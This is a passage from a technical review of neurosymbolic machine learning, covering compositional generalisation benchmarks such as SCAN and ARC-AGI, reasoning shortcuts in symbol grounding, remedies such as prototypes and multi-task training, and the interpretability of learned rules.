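| Labelled training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Median test accuracy | About 99% | Above 98% |
| Networks trained | At least 12 per generation | 1 |
| Passes through the data | 5 per network | 100 |
| Main kind of failure | Stuck on a bad rule for many generations | Occasionally did not converge |

The two designs were about equally accurate, but the hybrid needed much more computation. In one run it reached 99% accuracy in generation 74. With 12 networks per generation and five passes each, that took at least 4,440 passes through the data, or 44 times as many as the end-to-end network made. Thoma and colleagues accept the extra computation in order to get rules that a person can read.

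The experiment shows no saving in labels, since both systems received the same 20,000 examples. That is a large number for this task, because eight images with two possible values each form only 256 rows, so each row appeared at least 78 times on average in training. The test used new handwriting but repeated combinations from training. An end-to-end network could therefore succeed by memorising the right answer for each row, which would not work if the training data covered only a small fraction of the possible rows.

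The hybrid can fail because errors in its rules and its symbols reinforce each other. Suppose the system adds the rule "if the first two images are 1s, answer yes", and the network learns to call every image a 1. The model then always answers "yes". If 60% of the labels are "yes", it scores 60%, which may be the best score in its generation. One run stayed in such a state from generation 3 to 21. Most runs eventually escaped. Thoma and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by also training the network to reconstruct its input images, but this made no measurable difference.

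### Translating commands into actions

SCAN, a language test that Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), checks whether a system has learned a rule or only its most common uses. The system has to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. For example, "walk left twice and jump" becomes turn left, walk, turn left, walk, jump. The system is trained only on commands and their translations, so it has to learn from them what "left" and "twice" do.

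In SCAN's "length split", the training set contains the 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test set contains the 3,920 that need 24 to 48. "Jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times over, which takes eight actions. "Jump around right twice" (16 actions) is therefore in the training set, while "jump around right thrice" (24 actions) is in the test set. Anyone who knows what "thrice" means can translate the second command, but the best recurrent network in the original study translated only about 21% of the test commands correctly.

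Chen, Liang and colleagues solved the length split with a neurosymbolic model in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (2020). A neural network reads the command and chooses one small operation at a time, such as storing a partial result or joining two results. A symbolic machine carries out the operations and keeps the partial results on a stack, a list in which the last item stored is the first to come out. The network has to learn what to do with "thrice" only once, because the machine applies the same operation to a result of any length. The network found the operations itself by searching for sequences that produced the right translation.

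This model translated every test command correctly, but it learned from the full SCAN training set. The same design solved a smaller test with made-up words after 14 examples, and this is the evidence that such systems can learn from few examples. In *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020), Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues trained a network to write out the grammar itself. The network proposes sets of rules, and a program keeps only those that reproduce the examples. The network can find SCAN's grammar from a small set of commands because it was first trained on many other computer-generated grammars.

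Lake and Baroni showed in 2023 that practice of this kind can also help a network with no symbolic part. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, they trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own meanings for the words. In each task, the network saw a few examples and then had to translate new commands. It could not memorise the meanings, so it had to learn to work them out from the examples. Its error rate was below 1% on the SCAN tests that combine familiar words in new ways, but it failed on the length split, where the stack machine had scored 100%.

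A pretrained language model had already solved the length split in a different way. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave 14 examples to a version of GPT-3 and had it break each command into shorter ones. It translated at least 99% of commands correctly on every split, compared with 16% when it reasoned step by step without breaking them up. The model wrote its answers in a short notation, such as "jump" times three, and a small program expanded them. The model therefore did not have to produce a long output without losing count, which had been the hardest part for earlier networks.

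In *Compositional-ARC* (2025), Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues extended Lake and Baroni's method beyond language by training a transformer with 5.7 million weights to combine changes to coloured grids, such as moving and recolouring a shape. The transformer did much better on new combinations than the general-purpose models GPT-4o and o3-mini. Both this network and the one that writes grammars need very few examples of a new rule, but only after training on many similar tasks.

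### Finding a rule from a few puzzles

Mondorf and colleagues based their grids on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) that each puzzle in the first two versions shows two to six pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids that follow a hidden rule. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so nobody can write the rules into a system in advance.

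Suppose a puzzle has three pairs of grids. Each "before" grid contains several grey shapes, and the "after" grid is identical except that the largest shape is red. The solver must produce the complete "after" grid for a new grid of grey shapes. If the largest shape is also the leftmost in all three pairs, "colour the leftmost shape red" fits just as well, and the solver has to decide which rule is more plausible. Most puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in 2025, combine two or more rules, and its makers removed puzzles that a program could solve by trying every possibility.

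A program-search system looks for a short program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. Here it might find "select the largest shape, then colour it red". *NSA* (Batorski, Brinkmann and Swoboda, 2025) started from a language with 12 basic changes to a grid, such as recolouring or rotating, and added 15 more. With 27 changes, there are 19,683 possible sequences of three, even before the program chooses shapes and colours. The larger language could express more rules but made them harder to find. Of the 400 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's training set, the search alone solved 50 with the original language and only 6 with the larger one.

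Batorski and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer to suggest which changes to try on each puzzle. For a three-step puzzle, it suggests at most nine changes, which cuts the number of possible sequences to at most 729. This raised the number of puzzles solved from 22 to 63 out of the 400 in the evaluation set. Further training on each puzzle raised it to 75, or about 19%.

The transformer needed many examples to learn this. Batorski and colleagues pretrained it on 31,125 puzzles that they generated by randomly changing existing grids, and then generated 2,500 more for each test puzzle. No one had to label the puzzles by hand, because each was generated with a known rule. The process took about 22 minutes of computation per puzzle.

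Other researchers let a language model write the programs. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) repeatedly trained a model on its own attempts and solved 52% of ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, gave the paper second place in its 2025 awards. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman replaced the programs with instructions in plain English. A language model wrote up to 40 sets of instructions per puzzle and revised the most promising ones. This method still searches for an explicit rule, but a network carries out the rule, so the method has no symbolic part in the sense used here.

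### AlexNot and its rivals

In 2026 Case and Danger tested how well a program could solve grid puzzles without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, searches for the program that compresses a puzzle best, meaning a short program that leaves few errors to correct. For example, "Colour the largest shape red" is a much shorter description of three pairs of grids than a list of every cell that changes. AlexNot improves its candidate programs by evolution. Hand-written pattern matchers guide what it tries first by detecting things that people notice easily, such as movement or matching shapes.

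AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the equivalent of 16 out of 120 puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. The three best entries in the 2025 contest scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at about $0.20 per puzzle. AlexNot's score is not directly comparable with theirs, because those entries were scored on a private set of puzzles, while anyone can study the public ones.

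Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and scored 31.53% on the contest's Kaggle leaderboard. They conclude that the combination is better than either part alone. NVARC's 24.0% comes from a different set of puzzles, so the 7.5-point difference may overstate what AlexNot added. A gain is plausible, though, because AlexNot finds rules in a very different way and may solve puzzles that NVARC misses.

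The same search can find rules about change over time. A version called AlexNot-ODE used a few noisy measurements to rediscover known differential equations from physics, the life sciences and business. This task is closer to sequence modelling than coloured grids are, but AlexNot-ODE receives numbers and does not have to recognise anything in images.

Pretrained models score far higher on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Contest scores have risen just as much, even though entries must run offline and so cannot call these models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

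*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) argued that deep learning alone would not be enough. The scores of general pretrained models now count heavily against that view. These models do write out and reject many ideas before they answer, which resembles a search, but they learned to do this, and nobody gave them a special language for grids.

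### Examples per puzzle and everything before them

Every system receives the same two to six examples per puzzle, so by that measure they all learn from equally little data. They differ in accuracy and in what they had learned or been given beforehand. The table compares several systems on ARC-AGI-2.

| System | What it started with | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Hand-written pattern matchers | 13.33% | Public |
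| NVARC | A pretrained model and generated puzzles | 24.0% | Private |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Both of the above | 31.53% | Kaggle leaderboard |
| 76-million-weight model (2026) | No pretrained model | 35.69% | Kaggle leaderboard |
| GPT-6.2 | Large-scale pretraining | 95.8% | ARC Prize's own tests |

Faisal reports the fourth result, in which a network trained from scratch scored higher than the combination of AlexNot and NVARC. This counts against the claim that a small system needs symbolic help. The network did not start from a pretrained model, but it may have been trained on a large number of generated puzzles.

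In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde set a stricter limit, training a small transformer on only about 1,000 puzzles, including the examples (but not the answers) from the evaluation puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, more than twice the share that Batorski and colleagues solved with their neurosymbolic system. It solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot did better on ARC-AGI-2 without any training puzzles, which makes it the clearest case here of explicit rules reducing the need for data. However, it relies on human knowledge in the pattern matchers, which Case and Danger had to write.

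The large models, by contrast, need no special preparation by the user, but their pretraining is extremely expensive and running them can also be expensive. Greg Kamradt reports in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that one evaluation of the model cost $26,000. That was on the newer ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive games, so the figure can't be compared with AlexNot's cost per puzzle. Pretraining also doesn't guarantee success. Among models released in October 2026, Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL only 1.9%, far below the score of a program that runs for 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

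## Do the learned symbols mean what their names say?

Supplying the rule determines what the symbols mean only if the rule treats them differently. The workshop's rule treats cutting and welding the same way, so a perception module can swap the two and still yield correct final answers. This kind of wrong grounding is called a reasoning shortcut.

### Swapping two symbols

The formal definition compares the true symbols with the ones the perception module reports. Let g be the true symbols in an input, α(g) the symbols the module reports for them, and β the rule, which turns symbols into a label. The mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it gets at least one symbol wrong and yet

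β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g in the training data. The module misnames something, but the rule still gives the right label every time.

Suppose each step of a recording shows either a or b, and the rule is "eventually a and eventually b". If the module gives all images of a symbol the same name, it can name the two symbols in four ways. The table shows which of these namings give the right label for every possible recording, under this rule and a second one, "a, and later b".

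| Naming | ⟨a, b⟩ becomes | "Eventually a and eventually b" | "a, and later b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | ⟨a, b⟩ | Fits | Fits |
| Swapped | ⟨b, a⟩ | Fits | Fails |
| Both called a | ⟨a, a⟩ | Fails | Fails |
| Both called b | ⟨b, b⟩ | Fails | Fails |

The first rule requires only that both symbols occur, so swapping their names never changes a label. A model with swapped names therefore has 100% label accuracy and 0% concept accuracy. Under the second rule, one recording that shows a and then b, labelled "yes", is enough to exclude the three incorrect namings.

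Recordings can have any length, so nobody can check a naming against all of them. A program can instead run two copies of the automaton side by side, one on the true symbols and one on the renamed ones, and look for a point where one accepts and the other rejects. The automaton for the first rule has four states, so the program has only 16 pairs of states to examine. Umili and colleagues call a shortcut "unremovable" if it would remain even when the dataset contained every possible observation. Their search for such shortcuts uses common features of task automata, such as final states that the automaton never leaves. According to Marconato and colleagues, this search is more than a thousand times faster than trying every naming.

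In the workshop, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to name the four activities, and four of them fit every recording. Inspecting and packaging must keep their names because each affects the automaton differently. Cutting and welding can keep their names, swap them, or both take one of those two names. If all four activities are equally common, concept accuracy is 50% after a swap and 75% when cutting and welding share a name.

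### Red lights and pedestrians

Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop if its camera shows a red light or a pedestrian. The training images are labeled only "stop" or "go". A module that outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians would still make the car stop whenever it should.

More images of the same kind do not fix the faulty module. It already predicts the label "stop" for every image of a pedestrian, so new ones produce no error for training to correct. This is true even if the data contain every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the labels do not include the reason for stopping.

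The number of shortcuts grows quickly with the number of symbol combinations that share a label. A scene can contain only a red light, only a pedestrian, both, or neither, and the first three combinations all mean "stop". A module that can output any combination for any scene can output any of these three for each of the three kinds of "stop" scene and still get every label right. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groundings, only one of which is correct. In general, M combinations that share a label multiply the number of groundings by M^M, which is 10 billion for M = 10.

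The mistake becomes dangerous when someone changes the rule. For example, an autonomous ambulance might be allowed to pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. With the faulty module, it would classify a pedestrian as a red light and drive on.

Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that someone who needs only correct labels under a fixed rule can ignore shortcuts. But correct names matter to anyone who wants to inspect the symbols or reuse them with another rule.

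### What makes shortcuts possible

Symmetry in the rules can leave the meanings of the symbols undetermined, as with cutting and welding, but so can training data that cover too few combinations, even when the rule has no symmetry. Suppose a system learns digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so there are 60 ways to assign values to the four symbols that fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. Thousands of new images of the same two sums would not exclude any of the wrong ones. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 excludes all 59, because 5 + 5 = 10 determines the value of the 5, and the other sums then determine the 4, the 3 and the 2.

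The labels must also vary, because if every recording from the workshop followed the rule, a module that classified every clip as "cutting" would predict every label correctly.

Even when only one reading fits, some symbols can be harder to learn than others. Suppose the label is the larger of two digits and all digits are equally common. Then 1% of pairs have the label 0 and 19% have the label 9. Marconato and colleagues expect such a system to learn 9 more easily than 0, although 0 is the only label that identifies both digits.

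A third condition is the capacity of the perception module. Suppose two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the label records whether they differ. A module that processes both images together has 15 possible shortcuts. One that applies the same network to each image separately has only one, swapping 0 and 1 throughout. Sequence models such as NeSyA and DeepDFA already apply one network to every frame, which excludes many shortcuts across frames. Sharing the network doesn't help with two symbols in the same frame, such as a red light and a pedestrian, unless another system first separates the objects.

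The training objective also matters. If a second network must be able to reconstruct the input from the symbols, the module can no longer give two different-looking digits the same name. It can still swap their names, because the second network can learn the swapped names just as easily.

Even more shortcuts are possible when the system also has to learn the rule. Marconato and colleagues report that a system trained with labels on the symbols can then reach high concept accuracy without learning the correct rule.

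### Searching for shortcuts before training

A developer can look for shortcuts before collecting any images. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the naming of symbols as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver gives each output of the perception module a name without breaking any constraint. A task is free of shortcuts if the problem has exactly one solution.

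In the paper's first example, four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The constraints require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. If no two outputs may share a name, eight namings fit. Labeling the second output as 1 leaves two of them. (The paper gives four, which is correct only if outputs may share names.) Labeling the first output as well leaves only the correct naming.

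One test is to swap two names and see whether the constraints still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts, every such swap must break the constraints. This isn't enough to rule out shortcuts, because the constraints may still hold when three or more names are rotated. Suppose a machine must load, cut and unload in a repeating cycle, and recordings can start at any step. Swapping any two names breaks the rule, but moving all three names one or two places along the cycle doesn't, so three namings fit. If every valid recording had to start with loading, only the correct naming would fit.

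Their program searches for a second solution with answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to listing all solutions. If it finds one, it adds a constraint that excludes that solution and searches again. If there are k wrong namings, this takes at most k rounds. But deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The analysis also estimates how many labels are needed to identify the correct naming. In favourable cases, each label halves the number of remaining namings, so about ten labels would be enough to choose among a thousand. In the worst case, every ambiguous output needs its own label. Like He and Li's analysis, these figures assume that the module already groups its inputs correctly.

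### How often the symbols are wrong

Researchers test for shortcuts with rsbench, a collection of tasks published in 2024. In one task, MNIST-EvenOdd, each pair of handwritten digits is labeled with its sum. The training pairs cover only some combinations and always contain two even or two odd digits, so every sum is even. A module that receives both images can therefore get the sum right by labeling each digit as half of it, for example by labeling 2 and 8 as 5 and 5.

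Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained DeepProbLog on this task without digit labels. It named 8% of digits correctly, slightly worse than guessing, and used only about three of the ten names. On Kand-Logic, where the symbols are the shapes and colours of simple figures and the label depends on the pattern they form, its concept accuracy was 39%. On BDD-OIA, a set of dashboard images with 21 symbols for the reasons behind a driving decision, its macro F1 score for the symbols was 0.08.

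In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) report both concept and label accuracy. They tested an earlier method, soft grounding, which trains the module on a combination of symbols that agrees with the label and sometimes switches to another. Their second version keeps several combinations at once. They used MNIST-EvenOdd and Visual Sudoku, in which a model decides whether a four-by-four board of handwritten digits is valid.

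| Task | Method | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Sudoku | Soft grounding | 31.8% | 75.8% |
| Visual Sudoku | With several combinations | 27.1% | 74.5% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Soft grounding | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | With several combinations | 26.6% | 4.0% |

The Sudoku results are consistent with a shortcut. Renaming the digits of a valid board always gives another valid board, so all 24 ways of assigning the four names fit the labels equally well. An assignment chosen at random would give 25% of digits the correct name on average, which is close to the measured figures.

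On MNIST-EvenOdd, label accuracy is no better than picking one of the 19 possible sums at random. Each test pair contains one even and one odd digit, a combination that never occurs in training, so wrong digits that gave correct sums in training no longer do. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the training pairs, so it is unclear how often the wrong digits gave correct sums there.

Low concept accuracy can come from poor training rather than a shortcut. In *Time to Reason*, for example, models using Gödel semantics identified far fewer images correctly than models using Product semantics on the same tasks. Much of that gap came from poor training, which may be fixable without extra labels.

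### Labelling some of the symbols

The most direct remedy is to label some symbols and penalise the module for getting them wrong. In DeepProbLog's coin experiment, ten such labels were usually enough. Harder tasks can need far more, because a flexible module can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still mislabel the others. In the worst case, people would have to label every possible combination.

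Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. One labels every 4 and every 9 in the training set, or about 2,700 images if all digits were equally common. Another, entropy regularisation, needs no labels and encourages the module to use all the names about equally often. The table shows macro F1 scores for the digits. Semantic loss trains a network with weighted model counting, and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) use fuzzy logic.

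| Remedy | Labelled digits | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the input | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels on every 4 and 9 | About 2,700 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Labels on every 4 and 9, with entropy | About 2,700 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Prototypes | 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Labelling thousands of 4s and 9s helped little by itself because pairs such as 2 and 8 remained as ambiguous as before. Using one labelled image of each digit as a prototype helped much more. The variety of the labels therefore seems to matter more than their number.

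### Prototypes from a few examples

A prototype is a reference point for a symbol. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the prototype is the average of these lists over the labelled examples of that symbol. The probability that a new image x shows symbol c depends on its distance d from each prototype:

p(c | x) = exp(−d(x, c)²) / Σ exp(−d(x, c′)²)

The sum runs over all the symbols c′. If a workshop clip has a squared distance of 1 from the "cutting" prototype and 3 from the "welding" prototype, and is far from the other two, the probabilities are about 88% for cutting and 12% for welding. To swap the two names, the network would have to place cutting clips near the labelled welding clip and away from the labelled cutting clip, even though they resemble the cutting clip.

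Using prototypes and one labelled image per digit, Andolfi and Giunchiglia raised DeepProbLog's concept accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd from 8% to 97%. Ordinary pretraining on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies reached 64%. On Kand-Logic, prototypes reached 94% and pretraining 92%, so a few labelled examples were enough on that task with or without prototypes.

Their proof that one label per symbol can replace labels on every occurrence requires all images of a symbol to lie closest to the same prototype. This is plausible for digits but not for busy street scenes. For BDD-OIA, they labelled 126 images with all 21 symbols (2,646 labels), and the F1 score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. The standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.15, so even this small gain is uncertain.

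The method also needs a labelled example of nearly every symbol. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one symbol had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

Galván-López and colleagues combined prototypes with soft grounding in Soft-PNet. Before training, a solver lists the combinations of symbols that agree with the rules. For a pair of digits labelled with the sum 10, these include 1 and 9, and 2 and 8. Soft-PNet scores the combinations by how closely the images match the prototypes, then trains the network towards a weighted average of the best ones. The developer doesn't need to write the rule in a differentiable form. The table compares Soft-PNet with the earlier prototype method, using semantic loss, over ten runs each.

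| Task | Earlier method: concepts | Earlier method: labels | Soft-PNet: concepts | Soft-PNet: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 85.4% | 73.8% | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| Visual Sudoku | 98.8% | 91.2% | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| Kand-Logic | 91.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% | 81.6% |

Four labelled digits, one for each name, were enough to resolve the ambiguity in Sudoku. On MNIST-EvenOdd, however, the earlier method scored 85.4% in this rerun, compared with 98% in the original paper. The standard deviation was 17 points, which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to runs that ended in shortcuts. So one label per symbol makes a shortcut less likely but does not rule it out. Soft-PNet's lead of 11 points is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

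On Sudoku, removing Soft-PNet's random switching between combinations left concept accuracy almost unchanged at 98.5%. Keeping only one combination per board lowered concept accuracy to 73.0% and label accuracy to 50.6%, which is about chance. Keeping several candidates therefore helps a great deal when prototypes are used to choose among them, although it had not helped soft grounding without prototypes.

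### Training on several tasks

Training on a second task can rule out a swapped naming that the first task allows. If a model has to learn both "eventually a and eventually b" and "a, and later b" with the same perception module, swapping the names a and b no longer fits, because the second task depends on their order.

A second task can still leave more than one reading that fits the labels. For the system that sees only the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, adding labels for the product of each pair leaves four readings, because swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of 3 and 2. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding these labels, but incorrectly write that only the correct reading then fits. The table shows how many readings fit each set of labels.

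| Labels on each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Each added task requires one more label per example, unless that label can be computed from existing records. The data must also include examples that get different labels under the new task. For instance, a workshop rule against welding before cutting would help distinguish those two activities only if some workers had broken it. Pannacci and colleagues avoided the extra labelling by generating thousands of tasks in a simulator, which is rarely possible with recordings of real work.

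### Rules written as matrices

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) presents MatLP, a method meant to avoid shortcuts by changing how the rules are used to train the network. MatLP writes a logic program as a matrix and evaluates it with Łukasiewicz semantics. Each output of the network stands for one definite statement in the program, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". An extra symbol becomes true whenever these statements conflict with the label, and training pushes it towards false.

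One test of MatLP used MNIST-Half, which has only the digits 0 to 4. The first case has four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Later cases include up to three additional sums. NeurASP, an older system, computes its training signal with an answer set solver. The table shows concept accuracy.

| Added sums | Readings that fit | MatLP | NeurASP | Semantic loss | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
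| None | 3 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 3 | 1 | 80.1% | 91.7% | 19.4% | 0.2% |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 4 | 1 | 81.8% | 99.4% | 23.2% | 0.2% |
| All three | 1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 27.1% | 0.2% |

In the first case, MatLP learned the shortcut. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images, so its score matches that of a model that reads those two digits correctly and misreads every 2, 3 and 4. Adding the sum 0 + 2 to the training set removes all the shortcuts, because it determines the value of the 2, and 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 then determine the other two digits. Any errors that remain after that are failures of training.

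The improvement therefore came largely from the added sums, and NeurASP needed fewer of them than MatLP. DeepProbLog's score stayed suspiciously low, at 0.2%, even when only the correct reading fitted the labels. That is far below chance, and a shortcut cannot explain it.

A second experiment gives better evidence for the method. The network received no labels for the digit 6, only the rule that if an image turned upside down looks like a 9, the original is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s if it never classifies an upside-down image as a 9. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and semantic loss recognised none of the 6s. MatLP recognised 92.3% of them and DeepStochLog 97.7%. When 9 was the unlabelled digit, MatLP recognised 65.6% of the 9s and DeepStochLog 96.2%.

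MatLP needs no symbol labels beyond those the task already provides, but someone has to write extra rules or collect more combinations. Takemura and Inoue note that they tested only digit tasks and rules without variables.

### Reporting uncertainty instead

If no remedy is practical, a model can at least show which symbols are unreliable. *bears*, a 2024 method that Marconato and colleagues describe, trains several perception modules and rewards them for fitting the labels with different symbols. In the driving example, one module might call pedestrians red lights while another calls red lights pedestrians. Averaging the two gives an uncertain answer for both symbols but a confident one for green lights, on which all the modules agree. The method needs no symbol labels, but it requires training 5 to 10 modules, and the symbols remain unreliable.

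A single ordinary module usually can't express this kind of uncertainty. Under the rule "eventually a and eventually b", the probability for the recording ⟨a, b⟩ should be split equally between the readings ⟨a, b⟩ and ⟨b, a⟩. But if the module gives each step a 50% chance of a, and the program treats the steps as independent, ⟨a, a⟩ and ⟨b, b⟩ also get a quarter each. Both break the rule, so training pushes the module towards certainty about one naming, which may be the wrong one. NeSyA and DeepDFA both make this independence assumption.

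A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids the problem using a single model. It starts with all the symbols hidden and reveals them gradually, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. According to Marconato and colleagues, it matched or improved on *bears* both in how well its confidence reflected its accuracy and in how often it named symbols correctly on unfamiliar data.

These estimates can also reduce the amount of labelling needed, because a developer can ask people to label only the symbols with the highest uncertainty, which in the workshop would be cutting and welding. In tests with *bears*, this worked better than choosing symbols by the uncertainty of an ordinary model, which often assigns high confidence to symbols it has misnamed.

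### What correct names cost

The table shows how much of the saving from weak supervision would remain with each remedy for 500 workshop recordings of 20 clips each, assuming the four activities are equally common.

| Approach | Total labels | Condition or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 500 | Cutting and welding may have the wrong names |
| Several modules that report uncertainty | 500 | The names remain unreliable |
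| One labelled clip per activity, used as prototypes | 504 | Clips of each activity must look alike to the network |
| Separate marks for a second rule | 1,000 | Some workers must have welded before cutting |
| Labels on all cutting and welding clips | 5,500 | More than half of the original labelling work remains |
| Labels on every clip | 10,000 | No saving |

Prototypes would preserve almost all of the saving if four clips were representative. A supervisor could know this only by checking the module's names on more labelled clips. Measuring concept accuracy to within about five percentage points would take roughly 400 clips, which nearly doubles the number of labels. A pretrained vision-language model could supply some of these labels, but it can also misname symbols, as the symbol hallucinations in prompted systems show.

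## Can people understand, predict and correct these models?

A supervisor who receives the verdict "rule broken" from a neurosymbolic model can also see the symbols and the rule behind it. This explanation could be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the verdict. It could also help the supervisor predict the verdict on a new recording, or change a verdict as intended by correcting a wrong symbol or rule. The design guarantees some of this, but only experiments with people can show how much they gain in practice.

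### A tidy explanation that is false

Suppose a recording has five clips, and the perception module misreads one of them.

| Clip | What it shows | Symbol | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cutting | Cutting | Waiting |
| 2 | Welding | Packaging | Broken |
| 3 | Packaging | Packaging | Broken |
| 4 | Inspecting | Inspecting | Broken |
| 5 | Packaging | Packaging | Broken |

The model reports that someone broke the rule in clip 2 by packaging before any inspection. The verdict is right, because someone did package too early, but that happened in clip 3. The program applied the rule perfectly, and its explanation still blames the welder. The supervisor can discover this only by watching clip 2. (A model without an automaton can show the value of each part of the formula at every step, as Andreoni and colleagues do in a diagram of a five-step trace, but a wrong symbol would mislead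 its readers in the same way.)

As with NS-DR, the explanation is faithful by construction only from symbols to verdict. An ordinary neural network produced the word "packaging" from the pixels, perhaps because a cardboard box stood in the background, and the trace doesn't record the reason.

A faithful explanation also has to include the probabilities. NeSyA and DeepDFA pass values such as 0.6 or 0.95 to the rule, so a perception module could encode information in the exact value that the label "welding" doesn't cover. Researchers call this concept leakage. Rounding every symbol to true or false would remove that extra information, but could also change the verdict.

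A rule can be correct even when the symbols it uses are often wrong. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, trained a perception module on CLEVR's computer-generated scenes with labels on only 1% of 70,000 images. It named 71.4% of shapes correctly but only 21.8% of colours. Popper, a program that searches for logical rules, still found the correct rule, "contains a yellow sphere", from the module's output. A reader of that rule would probably assume that the system can recognise yellow.

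Popper needed more labels to learn harder rules. With 1% of the labels, it ran out of time on "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", and the rule became manageable only at around 25%. It could not find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" until 75% of the images had labels.

### What 273 studies measured

*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extract rules from a trained network, 71 add knowledge during training, and 123 make symbolic reasoning part of the model, as NeSyA does. The review found that researchers evaluate explanations in many ways and that studies with human participants are scarce, although it gives no count.

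The review by Stan and colleagues is also weak evidence for the size of any benefit, because they assessed faithfulness and data efficiency only qualitatively. They report that papers often claim models with built-in reasoning need fewer examples, but they do not combine the results into an average effect or show how reliable the saving is.

Its coverage is also limited because the database search excluded preprints and kept only highly ranked journals and conferences. The search missed important work on differentiable logic and concept-based models, some of which the authors added after peer reviewers pointed out the gaps.

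The review also separates rules built into a model from rules used only as a penalty during training. A network trained with such a penalty can still break the rule, so saying that it follows the rule would be a false explanation, however readable the rule is.

An older and smaller survey, *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), did count the user studies for temporal logic. It examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and none had tested this claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

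### Can people tell what a rule allows?

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults. The participants read rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTLf that also handles numerical quantities and time limits. For each rule, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win the game, some would lose, or no plan could obey it.

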